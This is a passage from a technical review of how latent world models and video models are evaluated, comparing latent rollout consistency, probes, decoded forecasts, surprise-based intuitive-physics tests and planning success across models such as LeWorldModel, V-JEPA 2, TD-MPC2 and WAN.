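Cheung and He originally aimed to improve the model by adding a training term that rewarded latents from which a small network could predict the physical state. On TwoRoom, E_pred fell by 91.8 per cent with this term and by 93.1 per cent with the same amount of extra training without it. On PushT, it fell by 42.2 and 39.7 per cent respectively, with widely overlapping intervals. Planning success was not clearly different between the two methods on any task.

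The improvement of more than 90 per cent came from five more epochs of ordinary training. Without the second set of runs, the researchers would have credited it to the new term, and their case would have been convincing because the gain appeared in every training run.

A similar precaution is necessary for planning scores, because they vary with the planner's random seed. With the same unmodified weights, changing only the seed moved success between 84 and 96 per cent on PushT and between 58 and 84 per cent on Cube. Cheung and He therefore used the same three seeds for every version of the model and compared runs that shared a seed.

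### Two conditions for a faithful model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider start from a definition of what a correct model would do. Let f be the true dynamics, and let r(s) be the latent that the encoder produces when the world is in state s. They call a model faithful if it meets two conditions:

pred(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a

r(s) ≠ r(s′) whenever s ≠ s′

The first condition ensures that the predicted latent matches the encoding of the world's next state. The second ensures that different states have different latents, so the encoder loses no information about the state.

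To test the first condition, they encode the start of an episode, run the predictor for H steps with the recorded actions, and compare the result with the latent of what happened. They call the score latent rollout consistency, or LRC:

LRC(H) = 1 − Σ(z_H − ẑ_H)² / Σ(z_H − z̄_H)²

The sums run over all test episodes and all coordinates of the latent, and z̄_H is the average latent at step H. LRC is an R² for the latent forecast, so a faithful model scores 100 per cent at every horizon. Because z̄_H is a separate average for each step, a model gets no credit if it predicts only how latents typically change with elapsed time.

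LRC needs no decoder, so it avoids the decoder's errors, but it depends on the model's own latents, and a quantity stored at a small scale hardly affects the score. A more serious problem is that a collapsed encoder can still score well. Suppose each clip of a moving ball has its own fixed brightness, and the encoder stores only the brightness. A predictor that copies the present latent then has an LRC of 100 per cent at every horizon, although the model contains no information about the ball. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore use a probe to check the second condition. They acknowledge that good decoding supports this condition but doesn't prove it, because states missing from the test data might still share a latent.

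### Perfect probes and corrupted dynamics

The cart-and-pole simulations by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider show which faults each measure can detect. The planner in these simulations used the simulator's true dynamics, with increasing amounts of noise, instead of a trained model.

When the latent was the true state, adding noise to the transitions lowered both LRC and the reward, but the probes still recovered the state perfectly. The researchers then passed the state through a fixed nonlinear transformation that loses no information, and again added noise. A linear probe did badly even without noise, because the state was no longer a linear function of the latent. A two-layer probe kept an R² of 1 throughout. The reward again fell with LRC, so relying on the linear probe would have meant rejecting a model that worked, while the two-layer probe would not have detected the failures caused by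 noise.

In another simulation, the transitions were exact but the encoder was noisy. LRC collapsed, while the probe scores stayed high and the reward could as well. Even under the correct rule, a small error in the starting state leads to a very different swing of the pole some steps later. The planner carried out only the first action of each plan before observing again, which probably limited the effect of these errors on the reward.

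A low LRC therefore doesn't show that the predictor has learned the wrong dynamics, because the encoder may have given it a poor starting point. The frozen decoder's one-step test is less affected because errors have less time to grow, but its excess can still include errors that begin with the encoder. For example, if the present latent leaves out the ball's velocity, even the best possible predictor will misplace the ball.

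### Position, velocity and reward in three models

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider applied these measures to three kinds of trained model. DreamerV3 learns from task rewards and by reconstructing its observations. TD-MPC2 learns from rewards without reconstructing observations, and LeWorldModel uses neither rewards nor reconstruction. The tasks were swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart, and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. The researchers trained versions of each model on images and on the simulator's true state.

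Two-layer probes recovered positions well from both versions. In most conditions their error was 0 to 7 per cent of that of the shuffled-label control. For velocities the error was 3 to 22 per cent, and the models trained on images were consistently worse. The table gives results for the cart and pole, including models that received the true velocities along with the images.

| Model | Input | LRC at 10 steps | Velocity error |
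|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 2.3% |
| DreamerV3 | Images | 63.8% | 9.5% |
| DreamerV3 | Images and velocities | 37.9% | 8.1% |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 1.2% |
| TD-MPC2 | Three images | 29.6% | 11.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | Three images and velocities | 80.8% | 1.9% |
| LeWorldModel | True state | 100.0% | 0.7% |
| LeWorldModel | Three images | 96.7% | 10.2% |
| LeWorldModel | Three images and velocities | 99.6% | 1.3% |
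| LeWorldModel | One image | 79.4% | 130.4% |

Supplying velocity raised TD-MPC2's LRC on images from 29.6 to 80.8 per cent, so missing velocity accounts for much of its low score. DreamerV3 got worse when given velocity. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the velocities reached the part of DreamerV3 that processes observations but not the part that predicts. The last row shows a milder form of the collapse problem. Velocity could not be read from the latents of a LeWorldModel that saw one image at a time, yet its LRC was 79.4 per cent because those latents contained less to predict.

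Models with higher LRC did not always earn higher rewards. TD-MPC2 solved the task from images despite its poor latent forecasts, and adding velocities hardly changed its reward. LeWorldModel forecast far better from images but earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when it received the true state. Improving its LRC from 96.7 to 99.6 per cent raised the reward only to 178. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider point out that swinging up the pole takes longer than the 30 steps of their longest test on this task, so accurate forecasts over ten steps may not be enough.

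TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 train a controller along with the model, and that controller can learn to compensate for poor forecasts. LeWorldModel has no controller and relies on a planner that uses its forecasts. Its low reward therefore reflects its forecasts more directly than TD-MPC2's reward does, although the planner and its cost function also affect the reward.

The test data favoured LeWorldModel. All the test episodes came from a policy that acted at random, and so did half of LeWorldModel's training episodes. The other two models learned from their own attempts at the task, which became more skilful during training, so some of their forecast errors may come from unfamiliar motion. This weakens the comparison between models, but not the finding that forecasts can be poor even when reward is high.

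The paper's abstract claims that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. This claim is too strong for the version of LeWorldModel that received the true state of the cart and pole. That version solved the task, and it had an LRC of 99.9 per cent after 30 steps and a velocity error below 1 per cent. The claim fits the models trained on images much better.

#### When the input contains everything

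Images are harder to learn from partly because they lack velocity and partly because of how they encode the state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also trained the models on the true state after passing it through zero to three layers of invertible nonlinear mixing, which preserves the information but makes it harder to untangle.

LeWorldModel's LRC and reward fell as the number of layers increased, and it solved the task only with one layer or none. With one layer, the position probe's error was about 0.5 per cent of the control's. With two, it exceeded 1.5 per cent, and the planner failed. Both errors are tiny by the usual standards of probing, so a tester who saw only the position probe would probably have approved both models.

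### Predicted latents unlike real ones

Fitting the decoder on real latents doesn't determine how it behaves on other latents. Suppose a latent stores a pole's angle θ as a point on a circle of radius 1, (cos θ, sin θ), and a tester wants to recover cos θ. One possible decoder returns the first number, and another divides that number by the point's distance from the centre. Both are perfect on real frames, where that distance is always 1.

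A predictor trained on squared error tends towards the average of the futures it can't tell apart, and the average of several points on a circle lies inside it. Suppose the predicted latents have the right angle but a radius of 0.9. The decoder that divides by the radius is still exactly right, but the other is off by 0.1 cos θ, which gives an excess of 0.01 if all angles are equally common. That is about 14 times the excess on PushT or Cube. More real frames wouldn't help the tester choose between the two decoders.

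Cheung and He checked for this by comparing the excess with latent drift, which doesn't involve a decoder. The two measures had a correlation of 0.85 across the fifteen PushT copies. Both led to the same conclusions about planning, so those conclusions probably don't depend on a quirk of the decoder. But the correlation doesn't rule out extrapolation, because predicted latents that strayed further from the real ones would increase both the drift and the decoder's errors.

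Within a single model, a step's drift was almost unrelated to its excess, with a correlation of 0.012 on PushT. Drift can therefore help compare copies of a model, but it is a poor guide to which individual forecasts are physically wrong.

Some decoders work better than others on predicted latents, as the linear probe did in Singh's TwoRoom experiments. Fitting several kinds and comparing their excess errors would give some idea of how much the result depends on the choice of decoder.

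### Fitting the decoder on predictions

Including predicted latents when fitting the decoder is an obvious remedy, but it can let the decoder learn motion that the predictor doesn't model. Suppose a ball always rolls 1 m to the right between frames, and the predictor only copies the present latent. A decoder fitted on real latents places the ball 1 m too far left in every forecast. A decoder fitted to map the predicted latents to the true next positions learns to add 1 m, so its forecasts are perfect even though the predictor still doesn't model the motion.

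*FactorJEPA* (2026), which models crowded street scenes, guards against this by fitting its picture decoder only on latents of real frames. It also selects the decoder checkpoint without using predicted latents. Choosing among several decoders by how good they make the predictions look would introduce the same bias, though more slowly.

*Mind the Gap* trains its picture decoder on predicted latents as well as real ones, giving the predicted latents half the weight. The study adds a second, higher-level predictor to LeWorldModel. A planner uses this predictor to choose an intermediate latent as a subgoal, and LeWorldModel's original planner then tries to reach that subgoal.

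Pictures decoded from predicted latents had a structural similarity of 0.983 to the true frames, compared with 0.991 for real latents, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average squared pixel error more than doubled, from 0.0040 with real latents to 0.0097 with predicted ones. These results show that the predicted latents retain most of the visual information, but they don't measure how accurate the predictions were before the decoder adapted to them.

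The predictions in that check followed recorded actions. When the planner chose the high-level actions itself, the decoded subgoals were blurry and did not show clearly where the objects were. The decoder had never trained on such latents, so it could have caused the blur itself. But control was also worse with the planner's subgoals. In PushT trials whose goal lay 50 steps away, the system succeeded 73.3 per cent of the time with latents of real future frames as subgoals, compared with 38.7 per cent in the best setting with subgoals that it replanned as it went.

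The latent errors from this experiment show how a planner can make a forecast look accurate. The table gives the squared error of a two-stage forecast against the latents of the recorded episode.

| High-level actions | Error at stage 1 | Error at stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From the recording | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| Chosen by the planner | 0.347 | 0.011 |

The error normally grows from one stage to the next, as it does with recorded actions. It shrank with the planner's actions because the planner searched for actions whose final predicted latent was close to the goal. The final error of 0.011 therefore shows how close the model's prediction came to the goal, not whether those actions would move the block there. Keeping the search close to high-level actions found in the training data gave sharper decoded subgoals and raised success from 38.7 to 48.7 per cent.

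### Plausible pictures of the wrong state

Decoding a forecast into pixels can also mislead, because a sharp picture can show the wrong state. Suppose a block covers 2 per cent of a frame, and the decoder draws it perfectly but in the wrong place. At most 4 per cent of the pixels are wrong, half where the block should be and half where it was drawn. The average pixel error will be small, although the block's position may be all that matters for the task.

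Liu and colleagues decoded PushT forecasts both ways. Their picture decoder, fitted only on real frames, passes its output through part of an image-generation model. They scored the pictures with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, where 0 means identical. Five steps ahead, the average score over 200 clips was between 0.018 and 0.031 for the five encoders they tested this way. Always showing the average training frame scored only 0.087 on a separate set of PushT frames, so the measure's useful range is narrow.

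They also selected the clips with the most motion, by a rule fixed before they looked at any pictures. In the top clip, the block moved 117 units and turned by 92 degrees. The state readout placed the predicted block 2 units from its true position for C-RADIOv3 and 17 to 89 units away for every other encoder. For ALPS, the error grew from 3 units after one step to 22 after five.

ALPS had the second-best average picture score of the five, 0.020, just behind C-RADIOv3's 0.018. The block moved much less in most of the clips (the median was 31 units), so large errors on a few difficult clips barely affect the average.

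## Probes and forecasts compared in video models

The models in the last section learned small simulated tasks, so testers could look up where the block or the pole really was. Large video models learn mainly from filmed scenes whose true state nobody recorded, so researchers often use a coarser test of whether physically possible clips can be told from impossible ones. A probe trained on labelled clips can make this distinction from the model's frozen latents. Researchers can also make it without labels by comparing the accuracy of the model's own forecasts, if these are less accurate on impossible clips.

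### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists show infants two similar scenes, one of them impossible, and treat a longer look at the impossible one as a sign of surprise. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted this test for V-JEPA. The encoder processes the frames so far, and the predictor forecasts the latents of the next frames. Surprise is the distance between that forecast and what follows:

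surprise = |pred(enc(past frames)) − enc(next frames)|

The researchers compute this surprise throughout both clips of a pair and label the clip with the higher value as impossible. V-JEPA is not trained for this task. It was originally trained to fill in regions hidden for the whole length of a clip, not to forecast.

Comparing clips in pairs is easier than judging each clip alone. Suppose a busy street scene has a surprise of 0.50 in its possible version and 0.53 in its impossible one, while a plain room has 0.20 and 0.24. Comparing within each pair correctly identifies both impossible clips. But no single threshold separates possible from impossible clips, because the possible street clip has a higher surprise than the impossible room clip.

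The largest V-JEPA chose correctly in 98 per cent of pairs on IntPhys, a set of synthetic scenes in which objects vanish, change shape or jump. It scored 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel, two benchmarks with a wider range of violations. Guessing would score 50 per cent. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks, as did two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These are best-case figures, because Garrido and colleagues picked the number of past frames that gave the highest score for each model and property.

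They also compared five smaller V-JEPA models with 20 untrained ones, property by property:

| Benchmark and property | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys, objects persist when hidden | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| IntPhys, objects keep their shape | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| GRASP, unsupported objects fall | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| GRASP, gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| GRASP, inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| InfLevel, objects persist when hidden | 72.1% | 52.5% |

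V-JEPA had no significant advantage on GRASP's tests of colour, solidity and collision, or on InfLevel's tests of gravity and solidity. Garrido and colleagues suggest that its frame rate is too low for such events and that object interactions are rare in its training data. Another possible reason is that surprise is measured as a distance in latent space. If the encoder's representation barely changes when two solid objects overlap, even a correct forecast would produce little surprise.

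High scores can also mislead. When an object vanishes in plain view, the latent changes abruptly, so even a predictor that only copied the last latent would have a larger error. Violations behind a screen are better evidence because nothing visible happens at that moment. Both V-JEPA and people did worse on these.

The training data matter. V-JEPA was almost at chance when trained only on Something-Something-v2, whose clips show short hand movements. When trained on 128 hours of instructional videos, it exceeded 70 per cent on every IntPhys property. Something-Something-v2 probably contains at least as much footage, with about 200,000 clips of a few seconds each, so a shortage of video is unlikely to explain the difference.

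### Where V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 hold motion

VideoMAEv2's encoder may contain the relevant information even though the model's surprise score is near chance. The score measures prediction error in pixels, where unpredictable texture can outweigh the disappearance of a small object. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of VideoMAEv2's encoder and of V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA. They averaged each layer's latents over all patches of a clip and fitted a linear probe to separate possible from impossible IntPhys scenes.

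In V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy jumped from about 50 per cent to between 85 and 95 per cent roughly a third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle third and declined towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar jump, but smaller versions did not reliably show one. So a probe could detect plausibility in a model whose forecasts had hardly reflected it. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) also reports a peak in the middle of the network, at layer 5 of a 12-layer VideoMAE.

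To find out which physical quantities the models represent, Joseph and colleagues simulated a single ball rolling in eight directions at seven speeds. Probes could read speed and the magnitude of acceleration from early layers, but direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the model. Information about direction is tied to particular places in the frame until that depth, after which a single patch is often enough to read it, and a probe fitted on one half of the frame also works on the other. In scenes with several moving objects, direction became easier to read at the same depth, but the R² for an object's velocity stayed below about 0.4.

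They then removed attention links between nearby patches in the V-JEPA 2 layers around the jump and probed again. V-JEPA 2 divides a clip into eight time positions of two frames each.

| Links removed | Direction (R²) | IntPhys accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 3 time positions | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
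| Within 3 patches and within 1 time position | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Joseph and colleagues conclude that direction and plausibility depend on the same local processing. The table only partly supports this. One removal reduced plausibility almost to chance but left direction largely readable, while another nearly eliminated direction but left plausibility above chance. The removals are also not all very local. One cut the links between time positions within three of each other, which make up 44 of the 64 possible pairings. Removing an equal number of distant links would show whether nearness matters.

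The study also found that the probes for direction of motion and plausibility used parts of the latent that overlapped no more than random directions would. Joseph and colleagues take this as evidence against a general-purpose physics engine that reuses one set of variables. But a linear probe might miss such reuse. A ball that suddenly reverses is implausible whether it was moving left or right, so plausibility need not be a linear function of direction of motion even if the model computes plausibility from it.

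Changing the ball's direction of motion, as decoded by the probes, took coordinated edits along dozens of latent directions. Editing all of them brought the decoded angle to within 0.5 degrees of the intended one, while editing only one left an error of over 80 degrees. The experiment checked the edits by decoding the direction again, not by running a forecast, so it doesn't show that V-JEPA 2's predictor would predict the ball moving in the new direction.

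### Attentive probes and surprise on similar clips

Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, compared linear and attentive probes on two benchmarks. In IntPhys 2, each scene has two possible and two impossible clips, and a probe scores only if it ranks both possible clips above both impossible ones. A random ranking would score one time in six. In MVP (Minimal Video Pairs), the probe has to label both clips of a pair correctly, which random guessing would achieve a quarter of the time. LTX-Video is a video generator, and the other models tested are encoders.

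| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 94.4% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0% | 58.8% | 36.0% | 89.9% |
| LTX-Video | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| Guessing | 16.7% | 16.7% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

About 97 per cent of the MVP pairs in this study come from GRASP and InfLevel. On these benchmarks, using V-JEPA's own surprise identified the impossible clip only 66 and 62 per cent of the time, respectively. The attentive probe labelled both clips correctly in 95 per cent of pairs, under a stricter scoring rule. The two studies used different selections of clips, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

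V-JEPA's encoder may hold information that its predictor doesn't use. Alternatively, the probe may have learned from its 5,930 labelled training clips what violations look like in these benchmarks. Punzo and colleagues kept the clips of each pair together when they split the data, which prevents a direct form of leakage. However, the training and test clips still came from the same sources and types of question. Training the probe on GRASP and testing it on InfLevel would help distinguish the two explanations.

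The IntPhys 2 figures are less certain because the test set has only 51 scenes. Results for V-JEPA 2's attentive probe had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across training runs.

### Forecasters trained on frozen latents

A trained forecaster can also add knowledge that the frozen model lacks. Joseph and colleagues trained a new predictor on the latents of each V-JEPA 2 layer and repeated the surprise test. Predictors trained on the middle layers did best, but the one trained on the first layer also did well, even though a linear probe there was near chance. The researchers think this predictor had learned the missing knowledge itself.

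The same doubt applies to the forecasters that Walker and colleagues trained on the frozen latents of nine vision models, one forecaster per model. The forecasters are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, so they can produce different futures from the same past. Walker and colleagues drew ten futures per clip, using indoor scenes for pixels and depth, everyday videos for point tracks, and driving scenes for object boxes.

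Models whose latents gave more accurate readings of observed frames also tended to forecast better. Part of this correlation arises because the same readout decodes both real and predicted latents, so a poor readout lowers both scores. Walker and colleagues report both scores but, unlike Cheung and He in their work on LeWorldModel, do not subtract the readout's error. The correlation was also weaker among the strongest models, and the best model at reading observed frames was also the best at forecasting only for object boxes.

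Walker and colleagues replaced the diffusion forecaster with one that gives a single prediction, which helps separate the frozen model's contribution from the forecaster's. They did this for 4DS-e, which learned by filling in hidden pixels, and for WALT, a video generator. In the table, a lower Fréchet distance means that the distribution of forecasts is closer to that of real futures. A perfect forecast has a box overlap of 1.

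| Frozen model | Forecaster | Pixels, Fréchet distance | Depth, Fréchet distance | Boxes, average overlap | Boxes, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4DS-e | Single prediction | 46.6 | 694 | 0.58 | – |
| 4DS-e | Diffusion | 31.0 | 533 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| WALT | Single prediction | 14.4 | 210 | 0.54 | – |
| WALT | Diffusion | 5.5 | 210 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Changing the forecaster cut WALT's distance for pixels by 62 per cent, even with the same latents. But the model that did better on a task with one forecaster also did better with the other, on all four tasks and every reported measure. The frozen model therefore seems to determine much of the ranking, at least for these two models, while the size of the score depends heavily on the forecaster. The best-of-ten figures favour varied forecasts, because the best forecast is chosen by comparing all ten with what happened.

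WALT can also forecast by itself because it was trained partly to continue videos from earlier frames. Its own predictions had a Fréchet distance of 3.23 for object boxes, worse than the trained forecaster's 2.47. For pixels, the distances were 6.55 and 5.46, although WALT's own forecasts had the best pixel accuracy of any model when scored clip by clip. Walker and colleagues attribute the weakness on boxes to training on pixels. But their test used features from a single pass through WALT rather than a fully generated video, which may also have hurt its forecasts.

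Many of the forecasts were too static. On a measure of change over time, real depth scored 193 and no model's forecasts exceeded 11. DINOv2, which was trained only on still images, gave some of the best depth forecasts, perhaps because the indoor scenes contain little motion. A persistence baseline would show how much of that success required prediction.

Walker and colleagues acknowledge that the forecaster is a possible confound, so they kept it small. They also normalised the latents first, because the forecaster sometimes performed poorly otherwise. Their results therefore apply to rescaled latents, and a model forecasting at the original scales might do worse.

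### Reading plausibility from a video generator

Video generators are mostly diffusion models too. They don't normally produce intermediate states for a real video, because they start from noise and end with a new one. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, obtained such states by running the process backwards. They compressed a real clip with the generator's own autoencoder, a separate network that turns video into a smaller latent and back, and then took 100 steps towards noise:

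Z_earlier = Z_later − Δt × v(Z_later, t)

Here Z is the compressed video, t is its stage between noise and finished clip, and v is the generator's estimate of how Z should change. At each step, the researchers recorded the activity of every block of the generator's transformer, averaged it over the clip, and fitted a linear probe to label the clip as possible or impossible.

At the halfway point, WAN-1.3B averaged 81.27 per cent over IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71.36 per cent for a version of V-JEPA 2. The probe scored each clip separately, so neither figure is comparable with the 98 per cent that V-JEPA achieved on pairs of clips. Two other generators, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B, also beat all the V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE encoders in the test.

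Esmati and colleagues describe WAN's figure as an average over blocks. If they averaged V-JEPA 2's scores the same way, the first third of its layers would lower the average. A network scoring 50 per cent in a third of its layers and 85 per cent in the rest would average about 73. WAN's best block reached 88.9 per cent, within the range that Joseph and colleagues found for V-JEPA 2's better layers on IntPhys. The ten-point gap may therefore reflect how many layers are informative more than how much physics the best ones encode.

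They used 60 per cent of the clips for fitting and 40 per cent for testing, but do not say whether they kept matched clips on the same side of the split. Any leakage could have raised or lowered the score. The test set was also small. An intervention on IntPhys used all 180 physically possible clips, which implies about 360 clips in total and 144 for testing. At 81 per cent accuracy, the sampling error would be about 3 percentage points.

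The paper's main control was a probe on the compressed video before it entered the transformer, which scored 50 per cent. So the transformer must have made plausibility easier for a probe to read. But the paper reports no control with random labels and no test of an untrained transformer, which might have had the same effect. On the harder IntPhys 2, all the generators and encoders fell to between about 55 and 68 per cent, and the two groups scored about the same.

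The ranking also depends on the probe. In Punzo and colleagues' results, LTX-Video was the best model on MVP with a linear probe and the worst with an attentive one. *Gen4U* (King, Mahendran and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect when classifying actions by probing Google's generator Veo 3. Linear probes worked best with about 60 per cent noise and attentive probes with about 30 per cent. King and colleagues suggest that at lower noise the information is scattered over patches, so a probe that averages all the patches misses it.

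Esmati and colleagues also probed for a launched ball's initial position and velocity. R² for position was at least 0.99 in all three generators. For velocity, it was at least 0.99 in two of them but 0.88 in WAN, the best model at judging plausibility. Each generator received the whole clip, including the launch, so these scores show that it retained information about the motion, not that it could predict the flight.

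With 20 backward steps instead of 100, WAN's probe accuracy fell from 82 to 57 per cent, although the video could still be reconstructed with only a mild loss of quality. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the physical information belongs to the exact path the generator follows. But in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) left that path by adding noise directly to videos, and they could still partly separate plausible videos from implausible ones in the middle layers. Following the path may make the physical information clearer without being essential.

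### Realistic pictures and impossible motion

*Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) tested six video generators, including Sora, Runway and VideoPoet, on fluids, optics, solid mechanics, magnetism and heat. It found that their physical understanding was severely limited and unrelated to how realistic their videos looked, though the models solved some cases. The generators date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence of how often current ones fail.

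Esmati and colleagues argue that generators encode physical laws that their own videos violate. They don't test this directly, because the probe is their only measure of whether generated videos follow physics. Motamed and colleagues did score generated videos against physics, but from other generators. A direct test would give one generator the start of a clip in which a ball rolls behind a screen, check whether the ball comes out correctly, and probe the generator's internal states during the same run. Probing during generation seems feasible. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) cites work in which probes of image generators' early denoising signals predicted the quality of the finished picture.

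If the mismatch is real, the simplest explanation is that recognising a violation is easier than producing correct motion. During probing, the generator receives the complete clip, including the violation, so the probe only has to detect that something is wrong, whereas a generator making a new clip has to work out when and where the ball should reappear. None of these studies isolates this difference.

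A generator might also represent the state correctly but apply the wrong rule. Esmati and colleagues cite experiments by Kang and colleagues in which larger video generators still failed at basic mechanics outside their training conditions and imitated the nearest training example. Such a generator could encode a ball's unusual speed accurately but then move the ball at a more familiar speed. This explanation has the most direct behavioural support, although the probes and the extrapolation tests used different generators.

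Alternatively, the information a probe can read may have little influence on the output. King and colleagues found that probe accuracy dropped sharply in the last layers of Veo 3, which they attribute to a switch from representing meaning to representing pixel detail. However, their finding concerns actions, and information can still affect the output after a simple probe can no longer read it.

Esmati and colleagues tested each block's influence by adding noise to one block at a time while the generator made a video. They then ran the video backwards and measured how much the probe's plausibility score fell. In WAN, noise in the first nine blocks had the largest effect, whereas the probe worked best at block 22. So the block where a probe works best may differ from the blocks where noise has the most effect. But noise in an early block can degrade the whole image, and the score may fall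 because of poor image quality rather than impossible physics. Measuring the loss of visual quality as well would help to separate these two causes.

If physical information fades when the backward process uses only 20 steps, ordinary generation with few steps might also lose it. Esmati and colleagues measured how the number of steps affects the probe, but not whether more steps make the generated motion more realistic.

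Training may give too little weight to motion, since a misplaced object affects few pixels. *Predictive Structure Improves Video Diffusion Dynamics* presents a method for further training an existing generator with a signal about dynamics from a frozen world model, without new videos. If the generator's motion improves, it may have learned new physics or begun to use what it already encoded. Probing it before and after training would help distinguish these explanations. If motion improved while the probe scores stayed the same, the second would be more likely.

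## Planning success as an outside check

Probing and decoding both require the tester to fit a readout, which can distort the result. Planning needs no such readout, because a planner uses the model's forecasts to choose actions and a simulator shows whether those actions completed the task.

### How a planner uses latents

Maes and colleagues plan with LeWorldModel as follows:

1. Encode the present frame and an image of the goal.
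2. Draw 300 random action sequences, each five predictor steps long.
3. Run the predictor forward through each sequence.
4. Score each sequence by the squared distance between its last predicted latent and the goal's latent, ‖ẑ_H − z_goal‖².
5. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest scores, and draw 300 new ones from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance.
6. Repeat for 10 or 30 rounds, depending on the task, then carry out the average sequence, look again and replan.

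This search is called the cross-entropy method. One predictor step covers five simulator steps, so each plan reaches 25 simulator steps ahead.

Planning success appears to offer independent evidence of learned dynamics because the planner has to compare actions that nobody took. A model that had only memorised what usually happens next would forecast much the same future for every candidate action, leaving the planner no basis for choosing. But the encoder, the distance measure and the search also affect the outcome, so a failure could come from any of them. Success on an easy task may not require an accurate predictor.

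### Planning with an untrained predictor

The door-closing trials described earlier, in which an untrained predictor did almost as well as a trained one with clean images, were part of a larger comparison in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*. The researchers trained an identical small predictor on the latents of each of four frozen video encoders: V-JEPA 2, its successor V-JEPA 2.1, VideoMAEv2, and VideoPrism, which learned partly by matching videos to text. A planner then used each model to open a drawer and close a door in Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. The table shows the combinations that the researchers reran with an untrained predictor.

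| Encoder | Images | Task | Successes, trained predictor | Successes, untrained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Clean | Open drawer | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Clean | Close door | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Snow | Close door | 28 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Clean | Open drawer | 14 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Clean | Close door | 7 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The paper attributes the exception, in which V-JEPA 2 closed the door in clean images, to greedy latent matching, since pushing the door steadily makes the scene look more like the goal. That explanation seems incomplete, because the planner still has to pick an action that brings the latent nearer to the goal, and a network with random weights contains no information about which action does that. Purely random actions never closed the door. Perhaps this particular network happened to lead the planner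 to push steadily in a useful direction, whereas random actions keep changing direction. Several random initialisations would test this, but the paper gives only one result for each combination.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026), a later study from the same group, repeated the control with three encoders on four tasks, including closing the door. Untrained predictors succeeded in 0.8 per cent of episodes overall. If every combination of encoder and task had the same number of episodes, none can have succeeded more than about 10 per cent of the time. The 27 successes may therefore be peculiar to one network, but the study can't confirm this because V-JEPA 2 was not among its three encoders.

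The result in snow is also hard to interpret because the encoder changed along with the images. V-JEPA 2.1 may have needed a trained predictor in clean images too. In snow, it completed 28 of 60 trials across the two tasks, closing the door 28 times and never opening the drawer.

### Ranking the encoders

The table compares planning success with the probe and forecast errors for the same encoders. A linear readout gave the object's position in millimetres. The perturbed column averages over noise, snow and missing patches. The last column covers a task that no predictor had trained on, in which the robot had to open a window.

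| Encoder | Probe error | Forecast error, 5 steps | Readout error, real future frame | Success, clean | Success, perturbed | Success, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 11.4 | 19.2 | 8.6 | 98% | 46% | 88% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 9.8 | 14.5 | 8.3 | 97% | 22% | 85% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 18.3 | 22.3 | 15.8 | 35% | 1% | 0% |
| VideoPrism | 20.8 | 24.1 | 16.6 | 32% | 7% | 13% |

The V-JEPA encoders did better on every measure, but the predictors' errors don't explain why. If the readout's error and the predictor's error are independent, their squares add, so the predictors contributed roughly 17, 12, 16 and 17 mm, in the order of the table. V-JEPA 2.1 had about the same predictor error as VideoPrism but succeeded three times as often on clean images. The difference more likely comes from the latents, either because they encode position more precisely or because the distances between them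 are more useful to the planner.

Within each pair of similar encoders, the one that forecast better on unperturbed images planned less successfully on perturbed ones. V-JEPA 2 succeeded half as often as V-JEPA 2.1, and VideoMAEv2 completed 1 of 180 trials while VideoPrism completed 12. The paper reports probe and forecast errors only for unperturbed images, so those errors could not have revealed an encoder that performs badly on snowy images. Repeating both tests on the perturbed images would show whether the encoder had lost the object's position or the predictor had gone wrong.

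The paper attributes the V-JEPA encoders' lead to training by latent prediction, but the encoders also differ in their training data and input formats. In the later study, the best encoder for distant goals was DINOv2, which learned from still images. The planner also got substantial help from following a series of frames from an expert's run instead of a single goal image, including on the window task, for which the paper reports no untrained control.

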